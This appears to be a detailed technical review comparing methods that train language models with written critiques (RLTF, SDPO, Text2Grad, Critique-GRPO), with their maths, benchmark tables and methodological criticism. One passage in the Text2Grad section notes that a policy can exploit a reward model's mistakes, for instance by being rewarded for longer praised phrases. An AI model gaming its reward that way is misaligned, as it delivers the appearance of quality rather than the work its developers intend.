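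Several newer methods also work without the requested critique that FCP needs at the time of use. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains the model both with and without feedback in the prompt, so that improvements made with feedback carry over to ordinary prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the model feedback on an attempt it has made and compute how the feedback changes the probability of each token. They then train the model to match the changed probabilities without seeing the feedback. This directly lowers the probability of the tokens that the feedback makes less likely, whereas FCP only associates the whole answer with a bad critique. On programming problems, the method reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO, over three training seeds.

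The model that sees the feedback can also limit training. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that its advantage over the ordinary policy shrinks as that policy improves, because nothing trains it to use critiques better. They therefore train it to distinguish successful from failed attempts, which reintroduces right-or-wrong rewards. Their method outperformed both standard reinforcement learning and earlier self-distillation on science questions and programming. On hard mathematics, and when training started from a base model, it only delayed the collapse that tends to occur with self-distillation in those settings. Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards alone worked best there. FCP differs from self-distillation, but Luo and colleagues' tie with GRPO also came from training a base model on mathematics,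 so that result especially needs repeating.

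## Training the first answer on the corrected second answer (reinforcement learning from text feedback)

The feedback-conditional policy needs a critique in its prompt even after training. Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) removes this requirement. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that critiques are available during training but not when people use the model. In training, the model answers a prompt x with y₀, a feedback provider writes a critique f, and the model writes a second answer y₁ after reading x, y₀ and f. Users see only first answers, so training has to improve those.

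### Rewarding both answers

An obvious approach is to reward both answers and run GRPO on the whole exchange, which maximizes the expected value of r₀ + r₁, the rewards of the first and second answers. The policy can raise this sum just by getting better at using critiques, but users benefit only from r₀. This is roughly what happened on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. After two-turn GRPO, 63.6% of second answers were correct. Only 35.2% of first answers were correct, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO, which uses no critiques.

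The objective may be part of the cause. In most of the experiments, the exchange ended once an answer was correct. If the rewards are simply summed, a correct first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns p₁ on average, where p₁ is the model's chance of correcting it. The difference, 1 − p₁, shrinks as the model learns to use critiques. Song and colleagues include a discount factor in their pseudocode, which could reduce the reward for later success, but they don't report its value.

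Two-turn GRPO doesn't always fail. In Binary Matrix, the model has to find the distance from each cell of a grid of 0s and 1s to the nearest 0. After two-turn GRPO training, it got 95.0% of first answers right, compared with 12.5% after ordinary GRPO.

### Imitating the second answer

RLTF-SD, the self-distillation method, adds a term to two-turn GRPO that trains the policy to give the second answer straight away. For a group of N exchanges on the same prompt, this term's update is

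(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(y₁ⁱ | x), with Aᵢ = r₁ⁱ − b,

where r₁ⁱ is the reward of the i-th second answer and b is a baseline. The model wrote y₁ with the critique in view, but the update changes the probability of y₁ given the prompt alone. So that revisions can serve as first answers, the prompt asks for a fresh solution that mentions neither the earlier attempt nor the critique.

ILF also trains on revised answers, but it imitates a fixed set of selected ones. RLTF-SD collects new revisions after every update and learns from wrong ones too. It still scores answers with a scalar reward, and it uses the critique to produce better answers to score.

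### A baseline that erases the signal

Following GRPO, one would set b to the mean reward of the second answers. As in GRPO, a group with equal rewards then contributes nothing, here to the distillation term. With right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of this is

p₁^N + (1 − p₁)^N.

At a success rate of 0.95 and a group size of 8, which Song and colleagues used, about 66% of groups give no update. At 0.99, about 92% do. So the signal fades as critiques become more effective, even if most first answers are still wrong. The actual share of groups without an update is probably higher, because problems differ in difficulty. If the model always repairs its answers to half the problems and repairs 90% of its answers to the rest, the average success rate is still 0.95, but 72% of groups give no update.

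Song and colleagues instead set b to the mean reward of the first answers. The table shows the advantages under both baselines for groups of eight, assuming the model revises every answer.

| First answers correct | Second answers correct | Advantages with second-turn baseline | Advantages with first-turn baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 for all | +0.75 for all |
| 2 | 7 | +0.125 if right, −0.875 if wrong | +0.75 if right, −0.25 if wrong |
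| 2 | 0 | 0 for all | −0.25 for all |
| 0 | 0 | 0 for all | 0 for all |

In the top row, the first-turn baseline reinforces all eight revisions, with a strength equal to the share of first attempts that failed, so the reinforcement weakens as first answers improve. The bottom row shows that a problem the model can't solve even with critiques still gives no training signal.

With a correction for the critique's influence, described below, both baselines give the right gradient on average, though the second-turn baseline scales it by a harmless factor of 1 − 1/N. But a correct average doesn't guarantee useful individual updates, and here two groups in three would contribute nothing.

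Another option is to subtract each exchange's own first reward, giving r₁ − r₀. This is usually noisier, because a single reward has eight times the variance of a mean of eight. It also gives no weight to an exchange in which both answers are correct, although the second may be worth imitating. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* pools first and second answers in a single GRPO group. If two of eight first answers and all eight second answers are correct, the pooled mean is 0.625, so the second answers still get a positive advantage there too.

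### Weights that multiply across tokens

The model samples y₁ with the critique in its prompt, but training should improve what it does without one. The standard correction for such a mismatch is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's contribution by

W = π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, f).

With these weights, the expected update equals the gradient of the first answer's expected reward. But W is the product of one such ratio for every token in the answer, so small differences compound. On problems from the 2024 AIME, Song and colleagues measured an average log ratio of 0.13 per token, a difference of about 14% between the two probabilities. Over a whole answer, the logs added up to 142, a factor of about 10⁶². Since the weights must average 1, almost every revised answer would get a weight near zero, and the average would depend on answers so rare that training would never sample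 them.

Rescaling the weights wouldn't solve this. The log ratio had a standard deviation of 0.55 per token, and the two averages imply answers of about 1,100 tokens. If tokens varied independently, the standard deviation for a whole answer would be about 18, or a factor of nearly 100 million in the ratio itself, so one answer would dominate each group.

The usual compromise is to clip the weights. Song and colleagues tried two versions of clipping, both applied token by token, but the weights still made training unstable. Training was more stable without the weights, and final results on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500 were better. Omitting the weights introduces bias, because the update no longer follows the gradient of the first answer's expected reward. The update instead pulls the policy towards correct answers that it writes after a critique, including ones it would hardly ever write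 without one.

The proofs that the first-turn baseline is unbiased apply only with the weights, which the final algorithm omits, so the evidence for that algorithm is experimental. In the same tests, the first-turn baseline clearly beat the second-turn one, and rejection sampling, which has no baseline, did worse than both. The tests covered two tasks, without repeated seeds. The unweighted update may also keep pushing down a wrong revision even when it is already very improbable as a first answer, and the tests don't examine this risk closely.

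### Predicting the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM (feedback modeling), also keeps two-turn GRPO but adds a different term. The model sees a prompt and an answer and learns to predict the critique, with the loss

−log π(f | x, y),

which gets a weight of 0.2. The term is ordinary supervised learning on fixed text, so it has no advantages that can vanish and no importance weights that can explode. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) traces the idea back to dialogue systems of 2016, which learned to predict a teacher's response to their answers. Critique fine-tuning uses the same target but does not train on the task's reward at the same time.

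Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques can improve answers because rewards carry little information when success is rare. If a fraction ε of answers succeeds, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reward gradient in any direction is at most √ε, so estimating even one component reliably takes on the order of 1/ε answers. The untrained model solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix problems, so it would need about 1,000 answers for such an estimate. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. A critique, by contrast, provides up to 200 words of training targets for every wrong answer.

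They also show that rewards may change the model's internal representation of prompts and answers in only a few directions, while predicting critiques also changes it in others. This analysis uses a simplified model and covers only the start of training, before the policy's answers have changed much. It does not show that these changes improve the answers.

After training with RLTF-FM, the model can also critique its own answers. Song and colleagues let it use these critiques to revise its answers for up to five rounds. Accuracy improved more than with reinforcement learning of self-critiques alone, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

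### Results across puzzles, mathematics and stories

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the feedback provider was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters. For mathematics, the learner trained on one of two problem sets, DeepMath or DAPO, which shares its name with a GRPO variant. For creative writing, it trained on LitBench, a collection of stories, and was also tested on WritingBench, whose 1,000 tasks also cover areas such as finance, law and advertising. The table gives first-answer accuracy in percent, except for the two writing tests, which use a scale of 1 to 10.

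| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
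| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both forms of GRPO on every test. The lead is very large on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, where a program generated the training and test puzzles in the same way. It is much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems come from a different source. After DAPO training, RLTF-SD beat GRPO on MATH500 by 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and Song and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across training seeds. However, all the scores come from the last checkpoint, so a collapse late in training would have lowered them.

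How much critiques helped the model before training did not predict these gains. On MATH500, critiques raised the untrained model's accuracy from 37.6% to 58.3% on the second answer. On Knights and Knaves they raised it only from 5.8% to 11.9%, and on the other two puzzles they made no difference. The model evidently had to learn to use critiques of puzzles before its revisions were worth imitating.

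RLTF-SD did better on writing, and RLTF-FM did better on most of the puzzles and mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques of puzzles and mathematics are easier to predict because they are more subjective. However, critiques of writing would seem to be more subjective, since judging a story depends more on opinion than checking a sum does.

The writing gains were smaller on WritingBench than on LitBench. RLTF-SD gained 4.60 points over the untrained model on LitBench but only 1.00 on WritingBench, which GPT-4.1-mini judged. The two tests differ in judge and task, so the gap could reflect over-optimization, limited transfer from stories to other writing, or both. RLTF-FM's lead over two-turn GRPO was 1.99 points on LitBench and 0.10 on WritingBench. Training used no KL penalty, so the loss did not directly penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

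### What the critiques give away

To test whether the content of the critiques matters, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the full method's benefit does not come only from giving the model a second try. Under two-turn GRPO on Knights and Knaves, the content made little difference to first answers. This is further evidence that without distillation, the model learns to use critiques but does not learn to answer well without them.

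This test can't show whether the benefit comes from feedback on the model's mistakes or from a larger model's solutions. Qwen3-235B, the feedback provider, receives only the problem and the learner's answer, not a reference solution, so it has to work out what is wrong itself. The prompt also calls for concrete hints and doesn't forbid revealing the answer.

Some of the published critiques reveal the answer. In one Shortest Path puzzle, the learner answered that no route existed, and the critique listed every cell on the way to the destination. In a mathematics problem, the learner used the right method but added two numbers wrongly, and the critique gave the correct sum, which was the final answer. These critiques are close to demonstrations, although text feedback is meant to cost less than writing out full solutions.

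A critique of an answer to a Knights and Knaves puzzle was closer to ordinary teaching, pointing out circular reasoning and suggesting that the learner test assumptions for contradictions. The learner's second answer was correct, but its fourteen steps only mention eliminating possibilities, without doing it. The reward depends only on the final answer, so RLTF-SD would train the model to imitate this incomplete reasoning along with the correct answer.

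RLTF-FM learns from the larger model more directly, because its targets are text that Qwen3-235B wrote. That could explain part of its lead in mathematics. The results don't establish how much of the gains come from the larger model. Three further comparisons would help: training the learner on Qwen3-235B's own solutions, forbidding critiques that contain the answer, and using a feedback provider no stronger than the learner.

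### Editing text instead of weights

Critiques can also improve a model's output without changing the model. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that repeatedly edits a piece of text, such as a prompt or the written formula of a molecule. An evaluator comments on each candidate. A language model then reads the best candidates so far and the accumulated comments, and writes a new candidate.

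Drug design aims to find a molecule that binds strongly to a target protein, and a simulation estimates the binding strength. One candidate scored higher overall than another but bound more weakly. According to the feedback, this was because it lacked a basic amine, a chemical group that lets the other molecule bond with the protein. The next version could add that group and keep the rest of the molecule. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer simulations on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules, and could keep improving candidates for up to 1,000 rounds.

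Scores remain in this loop, since the evaluator's report includes the simulated binding strength and the loop has to select the best candidates. But with no gradient updates, training can't diverge, and the model can't forget anything. The model is limited to what it can already do when given the right text. When Song and colleagues used their own implementation of Feedback Descent to edit the learner's prompt, the learner solved 5.5% of Knights and Knaves puzzles, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model. On MATH500 it reached 41.5% after DAPO training, well below GRPO.

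On LitBench, by contrast, it scored 8.25, better than either form of GRPO. A prompt can describe the kind of story a judge likes more easily than it can teach a model to solve logic puzzles. However, its WritingBench score of 5.30 was below the untrained model's 5.71. Optimizing text against one evaluator can therefore lower scores on another, though Song and colleagues ran only five rounds of edits on small training sets.

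### Matching token probabilities

Hübotter and colleagues developed self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) at about the same time as RLTF. It doesn't ask for a second answer. The model with the feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher for the first one, and the model without the feedback is the student. SDPO trains the student to reduce

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t and the teacher's probabilities count as fixed. Each possible next token then has its own advantage,

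log [π(token | x, f, y_<t) / π(token | x, y_<t)].

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is −1.39. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's token probabilities differed from the student's mainly where the code set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage.

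SDPO avoids both problems that shaped RLTF-SD. The student samples its answers without feedback, so SDPO needs no importance weights to correct for the critique. A group of attempts also gives a training signal when all of them fail, as long as the feedback changes the teacher's probabilities. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of how to raise expected reward, but they expect lower variance in return. Song and colleagues made a similar trade when they dropped the importance weights.

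SDPO's loss contains no reward, but rewards still help select the feedback. If any attempt in the group passes the tests, the teacher sees that successful attempt as well as error messages and test results. The two sources contribute about equally to the result on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark on which GRPO reached 41.2%:

| What the teacher sees | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
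| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 44.5% |

These runs stopped at step 60, earlier than the GRPO run, but they show no clear advantage for text feedback alone over a scalar reward. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of per-token advantages. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so the extra information helped even when all tokens in an answer shared one advantage, as in GRPO.

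On science questions and tool use, the environments gave no written feedback, so the teacher saw only successful attempts. SDPO averaged about 70% across two models and five subjects, and GRPO about 67%. Nearly all of that lead came from chemistry, where SDPO raised OLMo-3-7B to 80.0%, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. Without chemistry, the averages differ by less than half a point, and GRPO did better in biology on both models. Tuning each method separately for every task raised GRPO's chemistry result for OLMo by 11 points, to 67.7%. The figures are the best accuracy within five hours of training, so they would not show a later decline.

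SDPO's performance depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. SDPO clearly beat GRPO with larger models, but it was only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates worked better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse on stronger models.

Learning from failure helped most clearly on nine very hard programming questions. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one question at a time until it found a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO succeeded in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for keeping earlier feedback in the prompt. The teacher rarely solved these questions at first, so its assessments of individual tokens were useful even when it could not write a correct program.

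### Keeping the teacher from drifting

In SDPO, the teacher and the student share their weights, so each update to the student also changes the target for the next one. A mistake the student learns can reappear in the teacher and reinforce itself. Hübotter and colleagues tested three ways to prevent this. The first freezes the teacher at its initial weights. The second, a moving average, shifts the teacher's weights 1% of the way towards the student's at each update. The third, a trust region, mixes the log-probabilities of the initial and current teachers, with 99% of the weight on the initial one.

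| Teacher | Best accuracy up to step 90 | Average accuracy up to step 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights, no restraint | 36.1 ± 1.6% | 29.8 ± 1.3% |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7% | 44.4 ± 0.2% |
| Moving average | 49.3 ± 0.3% | 45.3 ± 0.2% |
| Trust region | 50.6 ± 0.9% | 45.6 ± 0.2% |

The unrestrained version eventually diverged, and its average was barely above the untrained model's 27.9%. The other three teachers gave similar results, so restraining the teacher matters much more than letting it improve. Even the moving average changes slowly, with the initial weights still making up about 40% of it after 90 updates. The margins are standard errors over three training seeds, so this is some of the better evidence on the stability of methods that learn from text.

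Another technique replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2 at any token, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit when the teacher assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the student.

Including the student's own attempt in the teacher's prompt tended to bias the teacher toward that attempt and made the student's choices less varied. The student's entropy, which measures this variety, was 0.23 instead of 0.38, and its accuracy was 3.8 points lower. In the science and tool-use tests, SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues found less repetition in them and regard this as more efficient reasoning, which is plausible because accuracy was usually at least as high.

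### When self-distillation fails

Later studies are less favourable. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested SDPO and a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), on programming, science, tool use and mathematics. In models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The study attributes the gains largely to overfitting and to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had, rather than to effective use of the extra information.

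The design of the original programming experiment strengthens this criticism. Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 LiveCodeBench questions. Half of the final unit tests were available during training. GRPO had the same access, so the comparison is fair, but it measures how quickly a method learns to solve particular questions. The science experiments did use separate test questions. On three benchmarks unrelated to the training task, SDPO's average fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, a smaller drop than GRPO's.

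*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* also found that the updates from self-distillation align only weakly with the gradient of expected reward. Replacing the reward with a teacher was already known to introduce bias, and this result suggests that the bias can be large, in which case the low variance of the updates is of little use.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review work on mathematics and identify the dominant failure as collapse, in which the model gradually loses alternative ways of reasoning about a problem. They argue that the teacher's extra information aggravates collapse, although other methods also suffer from it. They say three choices govern collapse: which tokens receive the most weight, what the teacher sees, and how the teacher and its guidance change during training. The entropy and divergence results for SDPO fit the second and third, but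 the review includes no experiments of its own.

Changing what the teacher sees doesn't always help. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave teachers a full solution, only the final answer, or a solution to an unrelated problem. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model already trained to reason at length, got worse in every condition tested, so for that model at least, the cause can't simply be that the teacher saw too much or too little of the solution.

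Part of the difficulty may be that an SDPO teacher only assigns probabilities to an existing answer and never gets to reason about the feedback. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites evidence that finding an error can require written reasoning, and examines whether the teacher's token probabilities point to known errors. In RLTF-SD, the model writes a complete new solution after reading the critique, and a reward is then used to check the result. Writing the solution gives the model a chance to work out what the critique implies, but it also brings back the mismatch between the two prompts that made importance weights unusable.

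## Turning critiques into word-level rewards or adding them to scores (Text2Grad and Critique-GRPO)

Two methods from 2025 combine critiques with rewards, unlike SDPO, whose loss contains no reward. Text2Grad converts a critique into rewards for individual words. Critique-GRPO uses a critique to obtain a better answer, then adds that answer to the group that GRPO compares.

### How Text2Grad finds the words to reward

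A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which words made it good or bad. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels spans, or stretches of consecutive words. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a prompt and an answer, reasons step by step about the answer's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and lists the phrases that the critique shows to be good or poor. For a summary, it lists at most two phrases of each kind. For code, its input also includes test results and error messages.

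Each phrase has to be an exact quotation so that software can locate it in the answer and work out which of the policy's tokens it covers. Tokens in a good phrase get a reward of +1, tokens in a poor phrase get −1, and all others get 0. In summaries, about 30% of tokens get a nonzero reward. Between 0.9% and 2.5% of the quoted phrases, depending on the task, don't occur in the answer, and the software discards them.

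During training, a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replaces GPT-4o as the critic. Wang and colleagues fine-tune it on GPT-4o's output to write the critique c and then the list of marked phrases S as a single text, using the standard loss −log p(c, S | x, y). This reward model has no layer that outputs a score, so software converts its list into numerical token rewards.

The reward model copies GPT-4o imperfectly. For code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor. The figure was 58% for summaries and only 46% for general questions, where the reward model also missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o considered poor. Wang and colleagues argue that missed tokens do little harm because they only make the update smaller, whereas a reward with the wrong sign pushes the policy the wrong way. By that standard the 46% is worrying, although GPT-4o may have left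 many of the mismatched tokens unmarked rather than marking them as good. Human raters were more favourable, accepting between 82% and 94% of the annotations in samples of 100 per task.

### One wrong sentence in a summary

Suppose the policy summarizes a post in three sentences of ten tokens each: "Ana lent her brother money in March. He has paid it back. She wonders whether to lend him more." According to the critique, only the second sentence is wrong, because the brother has paid nothing back. The token rewards then average 0.33, which can stand in for the single score an ordinary reward model might give. The table compares the push on each token under the span rewards with the push under that single score, for two baselines.

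| Sentence | Span rewards | Score of 0.33, baseline 0.20 | Score of 0.33, baseline 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lent money (right) | +1 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| He paid it back (wrong) | −1 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| She wonders (right) | +1 | +0.13 | −0.27 |

When a response gets only one score, training raises or lowers the probability of the false sentence together with that of the two true ones. Separating them takes many more samples in which the false claim appears alongside different sentences.

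The table simplifies the span method, because Text2Grad updates the policy with PPO, which also credits a token for what follows it. The advantage of token t is

A_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l · [r_{t+l} + γV_{t+l+1} − V_{t+l}],

where r is a token's reward minus its KL penalty, V is the value model's forecast of the rewards still to come, and γλ is a discount slightly below 1. If we take γλ = 0.95 and ignore both the KL penalty and the value model, the first token of the false sentence has an advantage of −3.2, but the last has +6.6 because ten rewarded tokens follow it. Six of the ten tokens in the false sentence would become more likely. A value model that expects a good third sentence subtracts this undeserved credit. So the precision of the method depends on the value model as well as on the labels.

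An accurate value model could in principle also locate the error when the only reward is a single score at the end, because its prediction of that score should drop when the false sentence appears. Span rewards make such predictions easier to learn.

To support early rewards, Wang and colleagues calculate that at γλ = 0.95, a reward given 20 tokens before the end counts 2.8 times as much for earlier tokens as it would if given at the end. This factor comes entirely from discounting and would disappear at γλ = 1. A more robust benefit is that the third sentence is no longer penalised for faults in the second, because its advantage includes only rewards from its own tokens onward.

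### Text2Grad against PPO

The policies were 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For summaries, Wang and colleagues used the 5,000 Reddit posts that Scheurer and colleagues had collected for ILF. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap with human summaries in wording and word order. The code figure is the average pass@1 over four benchmarks, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

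| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.4 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 25.9 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| PPO with one score | 26.2 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, spans without critiques | 27.5 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 29.1 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad leads PPO by 2.3 to 3.6 points. The paper's text sometimes gives larger leads, such as 6.7 points of ROUGE-L, but its results show 2.9. Text2Grad also beat PPO with Mistral-7B, by one point on summaries and nearly ten on AlpacaEval.

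In the fourth row, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique, and the resulting policy scored below the untrained model's 61.1% on code. The critique therefore matters even though the policy never reads it, because writing it first helps GPT-4o choose which phrases to mark.

Text2Grad and PPO differ in the source of their feedback as well as in where they apply rewards. PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's annotations, so some of Text2Grad's lead could come from better feedback. An ablation partly addresses this concern, since Text2Grad still reached a ROUGE-L of 28.6 on summaries with spans derived from human critiques. A cleaner test would give PPO the sum of the same span rewards at the end of each answer.

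Other ablations show that performance depends heavily on where the rewards are placed. When GPT-4o labelled tokens individually, it labelled about 70% of them, including many function words, and ROUGE-L fell to 19.6. Giving full reward only to nouns and verbs within a span produced 23.7, and concentrating the reward on the first tokens of a span produced 25.3. All three variants did worse than PPO with a single score. PPO with a process reward model, which scores an answer clause by clause or step by step, also did worse than single-score PPO, with 25.4 on summaries and 60.3 on code.

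### What Wang and colleagues measured about stability

Text2Grad's evidence on stability is a set of reward curves from training on code and general questions. The paper describes Text2Grad's curves as smoother than PPO's, which oscillated. But the two methods maximize different rewards, and a reward built from dozens of token labels will usually fluctuate less than one score per answer, even if both policies are equally steady. The caption lists three random seeds, but the paper gives no numbers for the spread between them.

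Wang and colleagues also claim that span rewards produce steadier advantages, but they support this only with argument and did not measure the variance of the advantages or gradients. They let the KL coefficient adapt towards a target of 1.0 for code, 3.0 for general questions and 6.0 for summaries, but did not report the divergence that the policies reached. Similar results across settings would be another sign of stability, but the method performed poorly with the alternative weightings.

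Text2Grad also does not test for over-optimization by tracking an independent judge's scores during training. The policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes just as it can with a single score. Token rewards may even give it another way to do so, since a praised phrase of ten tokens receives twice the total reward of one with five. The final scores on outside benchmarks make a severe collapse unlikely, but performance could still have declined from an earlier peak.

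### The plateau under right-or-wrong rewards

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with numerical rewards, a plateau in accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics with ordinary GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards, and its accuracy on validation problems levelled off at 45% to 46% after about 120 steps. Neither training for up to 420 steps nor raising the number of problems from 4,000 to 32,000 made much difference. Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason at length, levelled off at 65% to 67%.

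After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the trained model critiques of its failed attempts and let it try again. When the critique only stated that the solution was incorrect, the model solved 7% of these problems. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o, it solved 55%. The first condition roughly shows the effect of a second try alone, so most of the improvement came from the content of the critiques. However, GPT-4o's critiques can give away much of the solution. One published critique of a geometry solution identifies the faulty step, outlines the correct method and gives the correct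 answer.

A theoretical argument in the paper supports the same point. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each, and only one sequence is correct. With only right-or-wrong rewards, a learner may have to try up to S^L sequences, while a critique that identifies the first wrong step reduces this to about S · L. For five steps with ten options each, the maximum falls from 100,000 attempts to about 50. The argument assumes that the critic is always right about the first error and that the learner has no prior sense of which sequences are plausible. It covers how fast a learner finds a solution, not how steady the updates are.

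### How refinements join the group

In Critique-GRPO, the policy writes a group of first answers to each problem, and a critic or a checker assesses them. If none is correct, the policy rewrites them using the critiques. A small number of the rewritten answers are then added to the group, with correct ones chosen where possible. The best ratio was seven first answers to one rewritten answer.

The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the mean reward of the enlarged group, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Seven wrong answers alone would all have an advantage of 0. Adding one correct refinement raises the mean to 0.125, which gives the refinement an advantage of +0.875 and each first answer −0.125. If the refinement is also wrong, all advantages stay at 0. The objective averages first answers and refinements separately, so the single refinement has the same weight as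 all seven first answers together.

As in RLTF-SD, training raises the probability of the refinement given the problem alone. For the tokens of a refinement, Critique-GRPO replaces PPO's ratio of new to old probability with

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1),

where p is the token's current probability without the critique. Differentiating this shows how strongly each token counts in the update on log p:

weight = 0.1 · p / (p + 0.1)².

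The weight is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, peaks at 0.25 for a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.01 for a probability of 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that are unlikely but still possible under the policy. Zhang and colleagues describe the function as favouring low-probability tokens, but this is true only down to a probability of 0.1. The limit on the weight helps stability, because no token can dominate an update in the way that the importance weights of Song and colleagues did. However, the weighting again biases the update. Zhang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty to let the policy move further towards the refinements.

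### Results on mathematics and science

The main experiments used 4,000 training problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct refinements | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, critique states only "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
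| Critique-GRPO, critique adds the final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The Critique-GRPO abstract reports that Qwen models gained 15.0 to 21.6 points over their scores before this training. The method's lead over Dr. GRPO, the better of the two baselines that use numerical rewards, is 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B. Most of that lead comes from two small competition tests, AMC 2023 with 40 questions and AIME 2024 with 30. On the other six tests, the average lead is 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. Critique-GRPO also beat GRPO by 5.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 3.9 on Qwen3-32B.

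Nearly half of the lead on Qwen2.5-7B-Base remains when the critique contains only the reward, so that part must come from the second attempt and the extra weight on its rare successes. The ablation study supports this. Starting from GRPO at 41.2%, removing the KL penalty added 1.5 points, adding refinements written after critiques added 0.6, choosing better refinements added 0.7, and the weighting function added 3.1. The function acts only on refinements, so its gain also depends on the critiques, but critiques added little without it.

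Weaker critics worked about as well as GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own answers, about the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained for the task did slightly better than GPT-4o. More detailed critiques didn't help. Critiques of about 2,100 tokens gave 46.0%, compared with 47.1% for critiques of about 700 tokens.

### Entropy, and how refinements can destabilize training

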